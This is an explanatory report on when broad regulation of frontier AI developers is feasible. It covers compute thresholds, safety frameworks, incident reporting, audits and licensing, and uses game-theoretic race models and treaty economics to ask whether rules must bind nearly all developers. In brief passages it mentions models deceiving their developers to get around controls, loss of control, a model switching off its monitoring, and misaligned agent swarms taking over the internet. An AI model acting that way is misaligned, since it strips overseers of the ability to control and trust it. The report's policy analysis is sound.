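# When broad regulation of frontier AI is feasible, and whether nearly all developers must be bound

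## What would broad regulation of frontier AI be, and what does it mean for developers to accept it?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place, or propose to place, on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These duties often apply before a model reaches any user. The regulation is broad when it binds all or nearly all of these companies. Rules on the use of AI apply to its users. A law against biased hiring software, for example, applies to the employer who runs the software, regardless of who built the model inside it. Britain long preferred rules on use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes the government's view in a July 2022 paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and describes how the arrival of ChatGPT a few months later raised doubts that this would be enough.

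### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make one by training a large neural network on an enormous body of text, code and images. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights. The finished model can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer.

"Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, since a company could not tell whether the law applied to it. Legislators have mostly defined the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, first defines a "foundation model", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model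 when its training takes more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion elementary calculations). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (California code, CounselStack's copy), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is a company or other body that has trained such a model or has started to.

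Few organisations can do this, because a training run on that scale needs vast numbers of specialised chips and the money to buy or rent them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the number at "only a few companies", each making one or two such runs a year, and counted this as an advantage for regulators because a rule tied to computation would leave nearly all of the AI industry unaffected. In July 2026, US Representative Scott Franklin likewise described the targets of a federal bill as a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

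In late 2026, the main American developers at or near the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Meta and Microsoft. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

### What the rules ask of a developer

Policymakers who decide to regulate developers must still decide how much to require of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper comparing rules aimed at models with rules aimed at uses, notes that its proposed structure could include requirements ranging from mild to stringent. Current proposals fall into five kinds, which range roughly from least to most expensive for developers.

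**Publishing a safety policy.** Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer chooses much of the content, so the main burdens are staff time and the legal risk of breaking a published promise. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) notes that California and New York already require such frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds Illinois to the states with frontier laws.

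**Reporting incidents.** The developer must tell a government when something has gone wrong. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, which covers the July 2026 version of a US House bill, lists what would count as an incident: theft of a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A report can lead to investigations and lawsuits, and the company does not choose its timing. How much a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points to a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, that OpenAI did not report. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of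 the reason.

**Outside audits.** An auditor may check only whether a company has followed its own safety policy, or may also judge whether the policy is good enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo the compliance check every year. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed private body, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model.

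**Required safeguards.** The government decides, at least in outline, what precautions a developer must take. In September 2026, a group of senators was debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That wording would let the company choose the steps. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December, would give companies much less choice. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could enforce limits on how fast their capabilities grow. A developer under that law might have to give up capabilities it could otherwise have sold.

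**The power to block training or release** can take the form of an emergency order or a licence. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. The ranking by cost is only rough here, because a licence delays every developer at every release, while an emergency power burdens developers very little until an official uses it, and may then take a company's main product off the market for months. Hashim and colleagues find some power to block dangerous models in all three bills, none of which Congress has passed.

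### How thresholds decide who is covered

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity, such as training computation, with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value comes under more scrutiny. Legislators care about danger, which nobody can measure directly, and the report calls thresholds pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it begins, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

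Legislators add revenue or spending thresholds to computation thresholds so that the heavier duties fall on companies that can afford them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used only computation thresholds. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it showed that reporting based on computation is administratively workable.

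| Instrument | Who is covered | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations | Law | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations | Revoked | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| California SB 1047 | Models costing over $100 million to train | Vetoed | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
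| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Law | Mayer Brown |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $50 million in revenue with $1 billion in AI spending; further duties above $5 billion in revenue with $10 billion in AI spending | Bill | Office of Rep. Trahan |

Small drafting choices change which companies the rules cover. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count a developer's affiliates, so a laboratory inside a large group cannot pass as a small firm. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. But a company must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to reach the higher tiers, so a start-up that had raised and spent $2 billion on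 a frontier model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

A fixed computing threshold also falls further behind the frontier over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and after forty months they are a hundred times larger than a threshold originally set at the frontier. The law firm Orrick expects more developers to cross California's threshold as computing improves. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the state's technology department must review the definitions each year and recommend changes.

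A threshold based on training computation can also miss capable models. A model often gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts the computation used to run a model. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation to run it. California counts training broadly enough to cover some fine-tuning, but it doesn't count computation at run time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise holds that the initial stage of training, once the usual measure, has become a weaker guide as reinforcement learning and run-time computation have grown in importance. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures, because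 no existing regime has an independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* would keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. That seems about right, since thresholds make it easy to find likely candidates but are a poor measure of how dangerous each one is.

### Being bound and being willing

Coverage is the share of frontier developers, or of frontier development, that a rule legally binds. The two shares can differ. A law that binds eight of nine developers covers 89 percent of them, but if the ninth does a third of all frontier training, the law covers only two thirds of that training.

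Acceptance is a developer's willingness to support a rule, or at least not to fight or evade it. A company can accept a rule that doesn't legally bind it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, accepting its terms without being legally bound by them. The text provides for internal controls and independent audits, and Duball classes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Microsoft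 and the Chinese developers did not sign.

People disagree about whether that difference matters in practice. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar David Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that a company that invited its own monitors faces no such penalties. Amodei does want the law to follow, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. He also lists steps that Anthropic has already taken toward it voluntarily.

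A company can also be bound against its will. SB 53 applies to any developer that meets its definitions, including one that lobbied against the bill. A covered developer may still fail to comply, as the unreported RubyGems incident suggests, though the scope of the duty was unclear in that case.

Developers may also accept one rule and reject another. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in 2026, and *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing but disagreed about Washington's role. It may therefore be true that the industry supports mandatory testing but not that it supports licensing.

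### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that rules on frontier AI must bind nearly all developers may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true even if the other two are false. The *effectiveness claim* is that a rule reduces risk only if it binds nearly all frontier developers. The *willingness claim* is that a developer will accept a burdensome rule only if the rule also binds its rivals. The *passage claim* is that a broad rule becomes law only if most major developers accept it.

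The effectiveness claim could be true while the willingness and passage claims are both false. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If the chief danger is of that sort, one careless company is enough to cause it, and a speed limit that binds five of six developers may achieve little. Yet one of those five might have welcomed the limit while its rivals were still unbound, and a frightened legislature might have passed it over the objections of the rest.

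Suppose a rule required every new model to wait two months for outside testing. No developer would be willing to wait while its competitors could release at once. Testing only one company's models would still reduce risk by catching some of its mistakes, and a legislature with enough votes could impose the wait on everyone, whether or not the companies were willing.

The passage claim concerns political power, and SB 53 is a small example of it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to address opposition removed the bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. This is evidence that opponents could change the bill, but it does not prove they could have stopped it from passing. If most large developers did have that power, and used it against every audit law because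 they did not want outsiders reading their code, the passage claim would be true. Even then, audits at half the companies might have prevented accidents, and one or two developers might have been asking for an audit law even if it did not cover their rivals.

Companies often combine the claims into a single argument that they cannot slow down alone, that doing so would achieve nothing, and that Congress should therefore act only with the industry's agreement. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, evidence about how a company lobbies helps show which laws can pass, but very little about whether a partial rule would prevent an accident. The rest of this report therefore tests the three claims separately.

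## Why might a rule fail if it binds only some developers?

When a rule binds only one developer, that developer's rivals may speed up to exploit the delay, carry on as before, or slow down because they face less pressure. The effectiveness claim and the willingness claim both depend on which of these happens. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out how rivals will respond. The games below don't include a legislature, so they provide no evidence on the passage claim.

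### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each can race or restrain itself, for example by delaying new models to test them. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A firm that races alone wins 80% of the time. A disaster leaves both firms with nothing. The probability of a disaster is 2% if both restrain themselves and 20% if both race.

Suppose a firm racing alone creates a 10% risk of disaster. If both firms race, each can expect 40, which is half the prize multiplied by the 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If both restrain, each can expect 49. If only one races, it can expect 72 and its rival 18. Each firm therefore does better by racing, whether its rival restrains (72 instead of 49) or races (40 instead of 18). So both race, and each expects 40 when it could have expected 49 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's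 dilemma.

Now suppose a law binds only one of the firms. The other keeps racing, and the risk falls from 20% to 10%. The effectiveness claim is false here, since covering half the industry has halved the risk. But the willingness claim is true, because the bound firm's expected payoff drops from 40 to 18. It will fight the law, even though it would gain from one that bound both firms.

The result changes if one racer alone creates the full 20% risk. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but binding one firm now only cuts that firm's payoff from 40 to 16. This case supports both claims, and it fits dangers that one careless developer can cause alone, such as the swarm of misaligned agents that Amodei fears. The earlier numbers fit dangers that add up across developers, such as accidents in separate products.

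So far, the firms have lost only the prize if there is a disaster. Suppose a disaster also harms them, so that each ends up with a loss of 100 instead of zero, and that a lone racer still creates the full 20% risk. The last column of the table gives a firm's expected payoffs in that case.

| What the firm and its rival do | Lone racer creates 10% risk | Lone racer creates 20% risk | 20% risk, and disaster costs each firm 100 |
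|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| The firm races alone | 72 | 64 | 44 |
| The firm restrains alone | 18 | 16 | −4 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Racing is no longer always better. A firm does best to restrain if its rival restrains (47 against 44) and to race if its rival races (20 against −4). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Restraint by one firm still does nothing for safety while the other races. But a law that visibly bound one firm could be enough, because the other would then do better by restraining too. The effectiveness claim is therefore false if it means that the law must bind both firms, although both do have to restrain. A weaker form of the willingness claim still holds. A firm needs confidence that its rival will restrain, and a law binding the rival is one way to provide it. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if the firm thinks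 its rival is at least 89% likely to restrain.

### How rivals respond to one developer's restraint

In the two-firm game, each firm can only race or restrain, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes how much teams mind losing, called "enmity" (*e*), which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

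Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *μ*. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But disaster also becomes slightly more likely if it wins, and each of the *n* teams wins one time in *n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at its maximum, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risk to zero.

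Armstrong and colleagues did not examine partial rules, but one is easy to add to their model. If a law forces one of two bitter rivals to take full precautions, the other can take more precautions and still have a good chance of winning. Its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The bound team's chance of building a successful AI also rises, from a quarter to a third, because its rival now takes more precautions. Neither the effectiveness claim nor the willingness claim holds in this case.

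Both claims look much stronger with five teams. If the rule binds one team, the other four keep racing each other, the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%, and the bound team almost never wins. Binding four of the five lowers the risk to about 23%. The most important factor in this model is whether the unbound teams are still racing one another, because a leader with no close competitor can be careful.

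A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices were associated with a player's position in the race and with the opponent's behaviour. The race was short and stylised, and these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. If the pattern holds for companies, a developer that falls behind because of a rule will be tempted to evade it.

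The most direct study of partial coverage, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three developers who divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three. If they race at full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule common to all three, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

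If only one developer follows that rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that would occur if all three followed the rule. That is a meaningful share, but the rule is extreme, since it leaves the restrained developer with almost no capability research. A milder limit of 10% of computing power gives a similar share, 30%.

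Part of the shortfall comes from how independent risks combine. If three equal and independent sources of danger together create a 75% risk, removing one lowers the total to 60%, removing a second lowers it to 37%, and removing the last lowers it to zero. The last removal cuts the risk by 37 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first. When the total risk is only a few percent, each removal cuts it by almost the same amount. So people who think catastrophe is very likely have a better reason to insist on binding nearly all developers than people who think it is a small but serious possibility.

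Gan also calculates that three developers acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a developer racing on its own would require 8.3 points. The racing developer requires more because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and because a month's delay lowers its odds of winning the market. A voluntary promise to slow down would therefore not last, which supports the willingness claim.

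These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model reproduced the assumed speed of the race. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the market prize is small compared with what each developer would keep anyway, the rivals' response reverses, and they speed up slightly when one developer slows a little.

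### Restraint that depends on trust

The assurance game has a practical attraction: developers in it want to cooperate and need only a reason to believe that others will. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out what would provide one. A developer who expects its rival to cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

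where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. The 89% threshold in the two-firm game comes from this formula. Cooperation becomes more likely when trust is higher, when the gains from joint restraint are larger, when being left alone costs less, when cheating pays less, and when a race would be worse for everyone.

Governments can influence most of these factors without binding every developer to the same rule. For instance, legal liability for accidents makes cheating less profitable, and inspections can build trust. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse. The changes needed therefore depend on which game the leading developers think they are in.

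Some AI developers' chief executives have described something like an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why such an agreement is hard. In its model, two firms advance a technology that carries a greater risk of disaster as it becomes more powerful, and a firm that stops can't start again.

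If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then find it best to stop too, so no law has to bind both. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no firm gains by changing alone) ends in disaster. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

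A second paper by the same economists lets firms slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Danger appears when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own technology advances and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

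- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), steady restraint cannot last, because each firm can earn more by racing even if its rival responds by racing too.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and restraint can both sustain themselves, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, universal racing cannot last, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

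With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. A leader who slows down alone and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. Above the upper cutoff, the willingness claim is false, because fear for its own profits is enough to make a leader slow down. Below the lower cutoff, the claim is true but of little use, because firms would rather race than accept even a rule that bound all of them. Developers will therefore accept a universal rule only if they think the danger is large enough to threaten their own profits.

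Secrecy weakens restraint in this model too. If firms can hide new systems until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay, the more attractive cheating becomes. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would shorten that delay.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that more information is more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and *μ* at 1, the risk rises from 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability to 67% when everybody does. The results differ because teams in the older model learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, so a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms observe each other's conduct over time and can respond to it. This supports monitoring whether developers keep to a limit, but gives less support for publishing exactly how close they are to one another.

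Fear of a shared disaster does not always stop firms from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even though they expect to lose by it. Kapelko (2026) explains the algebra in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares being first with being second. Each firm therefore races whenever being first is better than being second, however bad both are. If the winner takes everything, a suicide region exists for any expected damage above zero.

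In the last column of the table, by contrast, the harm from a disaster made restraint worthwhile, because a firm that held back could lower the risk, provided its rival held back too. In the preemption model, someone will deploy the technology in any case, and the firm decides only whether to be first. A developer who says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is describing this model, and only a credible limit on other developers would change its decision.

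### Rules that do nothing, or do harm

In the models so far, more restraint is good for everyone. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when that is true. They simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers give up some of their payoff in every round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers give up nothing and advance at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything.

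In a short race the final prize dwarfs both the cost of safety and the income earned along the way, so only speed and risk matter. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive *s* times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − *p*. Universal safety is better when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Developers may still choose to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, safe developers earn more only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

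These two boundaries divide races into three regions. When cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the boundaries are at risks of 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety by themselves, so a rule is unnecessary. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but developers drift towards unsafe development, so regulation helps. This middle region is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67% and an assurance game above that. Below 33%, developers choose unsafe development, which Han and colleagues also count as the best outcome, so a rule does harm by slowing progress.

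Whether a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking depends on whose losses count. Welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, and in the basic version the harm falls on the developer who took the risk. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries when the racers shared the harm, but the model doesn't count losses to people outside the race. The lowest region is therefore a poor guide to disasters that would mostly hurt the public. The result about long races is more useful. When regular income matters more than a distant prize, safe developers do well, and so do those who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

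A regulator who accepted the three regions would still have to know which one the industry was in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers may pledge to be safe before a race begins. The pledge takes effect only if all parties to the race agree to it, much like a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries join. If a developer makes the pledge and then cuts corners, either the rival it deceived or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows its development. Developers who refuse to pledge face no penalty.

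This arrangement produced more safety in the middle region than punishment alone did, and it left developers free to take risks where doing so was beneficial. It could avoid the problem raised by the willingness claim, since no developer has to accept a rule that a rival escapes. But the penalty is essential. The White House commitment of September 2026 has no penalty, as Gan points out, and it does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in every developer's safety research would cut the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the developers would use some of the extra safety to race faster.

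A rule can also lower safety directly. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled two companies that work on a product in turn. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine. Each makes the product somewhat safer, and they share the revenue.

In the simplest version, with round numbers, each unit of safety in the product brings in revenue of 2, which the generalist and the specialist split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each makes a profit of 0.75. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.8. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the generalist can now add nothing, because the law forces the specialist to make up the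 difference. The generalist's profit rises to 0.8, the specialist's falls to 0.16, and the product's safety drops from 1 to 0.8.

Binding both companies works much better. If the generalist must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84, more than it did without any rule. Binding only the generalist raises safety to 1.1, which is half the gain. Binding only the specialist to the higher standard also raises safety to 1.2, but the generalist then does just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit.

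Laufer and colleagues studied firms along a supply chain, where one company's work on safety can replace another's in the same product. Their result is not evidence that a rule on some frontier developers makes the others less safe. If a law makes Anthropic test its models more thoroughly, OpenAI's models do not become safer as a result, so OpenAI has no new reason to do less. The result is relevant to the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses, because weak rules on use alone may give model developers a reason to leave safety to their customers.

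### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these models give a large reward to whoever finishes first. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI would always work this way. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the race may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. In the main case of Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Making the contest half as decisive cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49% without any rule. If customers can easily switch to a better model released later, developers can accept more delay, and the willingness claim is much weaker.

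In most of the models, developers also know the risks and agree about them. Real developers disagree, and even a small difference in their risk estimates can undo an agreement. In the last column of the table, both firms believed that racing alone carried a 20% risk of disaster. A firm that put that risk below about 18% would expect to gain more from racing than from joint restraint, and would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Askell and colleagues warned that developers may be overconfident because it is hard to measure how safe a system is. The least worried developer is then most likely to stay outside a voluntary agreement, and a law does more good by binding that developer than by binding one that was already careful.

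Finally, nearly all the models treat safety as something that slows a developer down or costs it money, but customers may want it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally led to more investment in safety. Customers won't pay to prevent harm that falls entirely on other people, so this incentive helps more with unreliable products than with catastrophes.

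How much a rule delays a firm also matters. In the first version of the two-firm game, restraint cut a lone firm's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, and the firm fought the rule. Had the rule left it with a chance above about 44%, the firm would have gained by accepting the rule alone, because the lower risk of disaster would have outweighed the lost ground. Publishing a safety policy or reporting incidents probably lowers a developer's chance of winning by less than those six or so percentage points. Waiting months for a licence while competitors release new models could lower it by far more. The willingness claim is therefore much more plausible for licences and speed limits than for transparency rules.

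## How much coverage is enough, and what did other industries need?

The coverage a rule needs depends on how harm adds up across developers, how quickly unbound developers can replace bound ones, and how much the rule slows the firms it binds. A duty to report incidents can do some good even if it binds only a few developers, while a pause may do none unless it binds nearly everyone who could build the same model.

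### What sets the coverage a rule needs

As in the two-firm game, partial coverage does more against harms that add up across developers than against harms that one careless firm can cause alone. A rule that covers 80% of medical chatbot use can address about 80% of the harm from bad advice. But if four of the five best models refuse to help a terrorist build a biological weapon, the terrorist will use the fifth. A careless developer whose models are years behind matters much less, because its models may be unable to help.

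Work can also move from bound firms to unbound ones. Economists who study climate treaties call this leakage: when some countries cut their emissions, polluting industries grow in the others. Suppose a rule removes a fraction *r* of the harm from the work it covers, but a fraction *d* of that work moves to unbound firms, where it does *h* times as much harm as before. For each unit of harm that the bound firms used to cause, the rule prevents

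*r*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*h* − 1).

The first term is the gain from the work that stays, and the second is the extra harm from the work that moves.

In an invented example, unbound firms cause 1.5 times as much harm as bound firms for the same work (*h* = 1.5). A reporting duty might remove 20% of the bound firms' harm and drive 1% of their work to unbound firms, which would prevent about 19% of the harm that the bound firms used to cause. A pause removes all the harm from the work it stops, but if unbound firms pick up 80% of that work, total harm rises by 20% of what the bound firms used to cause. The pause helps only if unbound firms pick up less than two thirds of the work. They will pick up less when few of them can do it, so a pause needs high coverage.

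How quickly holdouts catch up also limits what a pause can achieve. If the leaders stop for twelve months and an unbound rival is four months behind, the rival reaches the leaders' old position after four months and then moves past it, so the pause delays the next generation of AI by four months. The delay is longer if the rival was learning from the leaders' published research or copying their models' answers, because the pause leaves it less to learn from.

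Reporting has another advantage when coverage is low, because one company's report can help the others. If a model at one laboratory finds a way to switch off its monitoring, engineers at other companies can check for the same fault, whether or not the law binds those companies. Officials would still hear nothing about accidents at unbound companies, and a report comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. Outside audits need more coverage than reporting but less than a pause, and how much depends mostly on how long they delay a release.

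### Why a country would join when it could stay out

Countries join treaties only by choice, because nobody can bind a government the way a legislature can bind a company. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled agreements that no third party can enforce. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would gain by joining.

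In a simple example, ten countries share the same air. Cleaning up costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. No country will clean up alone, because it would pay 5 to gain 2. If all ten clean up, each pays 5, gets 20 and is 15 better off.

Yet only three will sign. With three members, each gets 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would each get 4 for giving up 5, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose its net gain. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets 6 without giving up anything, and as a member it would get 8 and give up 5, leaving it with 3. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that without further incentives, typically only two or three countries join in such models.

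Suppose a minimum participation condition lets the treaty take effect only once all ten countries have ratified it. A country that stays out then gets nothing, and one that joins gets 15. This works only if a holdout believes the other nine would let the treaty lapse. They might not, because they would each be 13 better off going ahead without the holdout, which would then get 18. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) lets countries choose the threshold themselves. They adopt a binding one, but it produces only a partial coalition.

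Trade restrictions are a stronger incentive. Suppose there are ten countries, treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading link lowers both countries' payoffs by 1. When three countries have joined, a fourth still does better outside, with 3 instead of −3. When seven have joined, the eighth does better inside, with 9 instead of 7. Once all ten have joined, a country that left would fall from 15 to 9. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that a treaty with trade restrictions therefore has a tipping point, because each country prefers to join if enough others do. Trade restrictions also work well with a ratification threshold. If the treaty and its restrictions take effect only when eight countries have ratified, the early signers risk nothing while they wait, and the last two then have good reason to follow.

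The trade restriction also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt the threat to use it. Leakage makes the threat believable, because a country that has lost factories to an outsider gains something by shutting out that outsider's goods.

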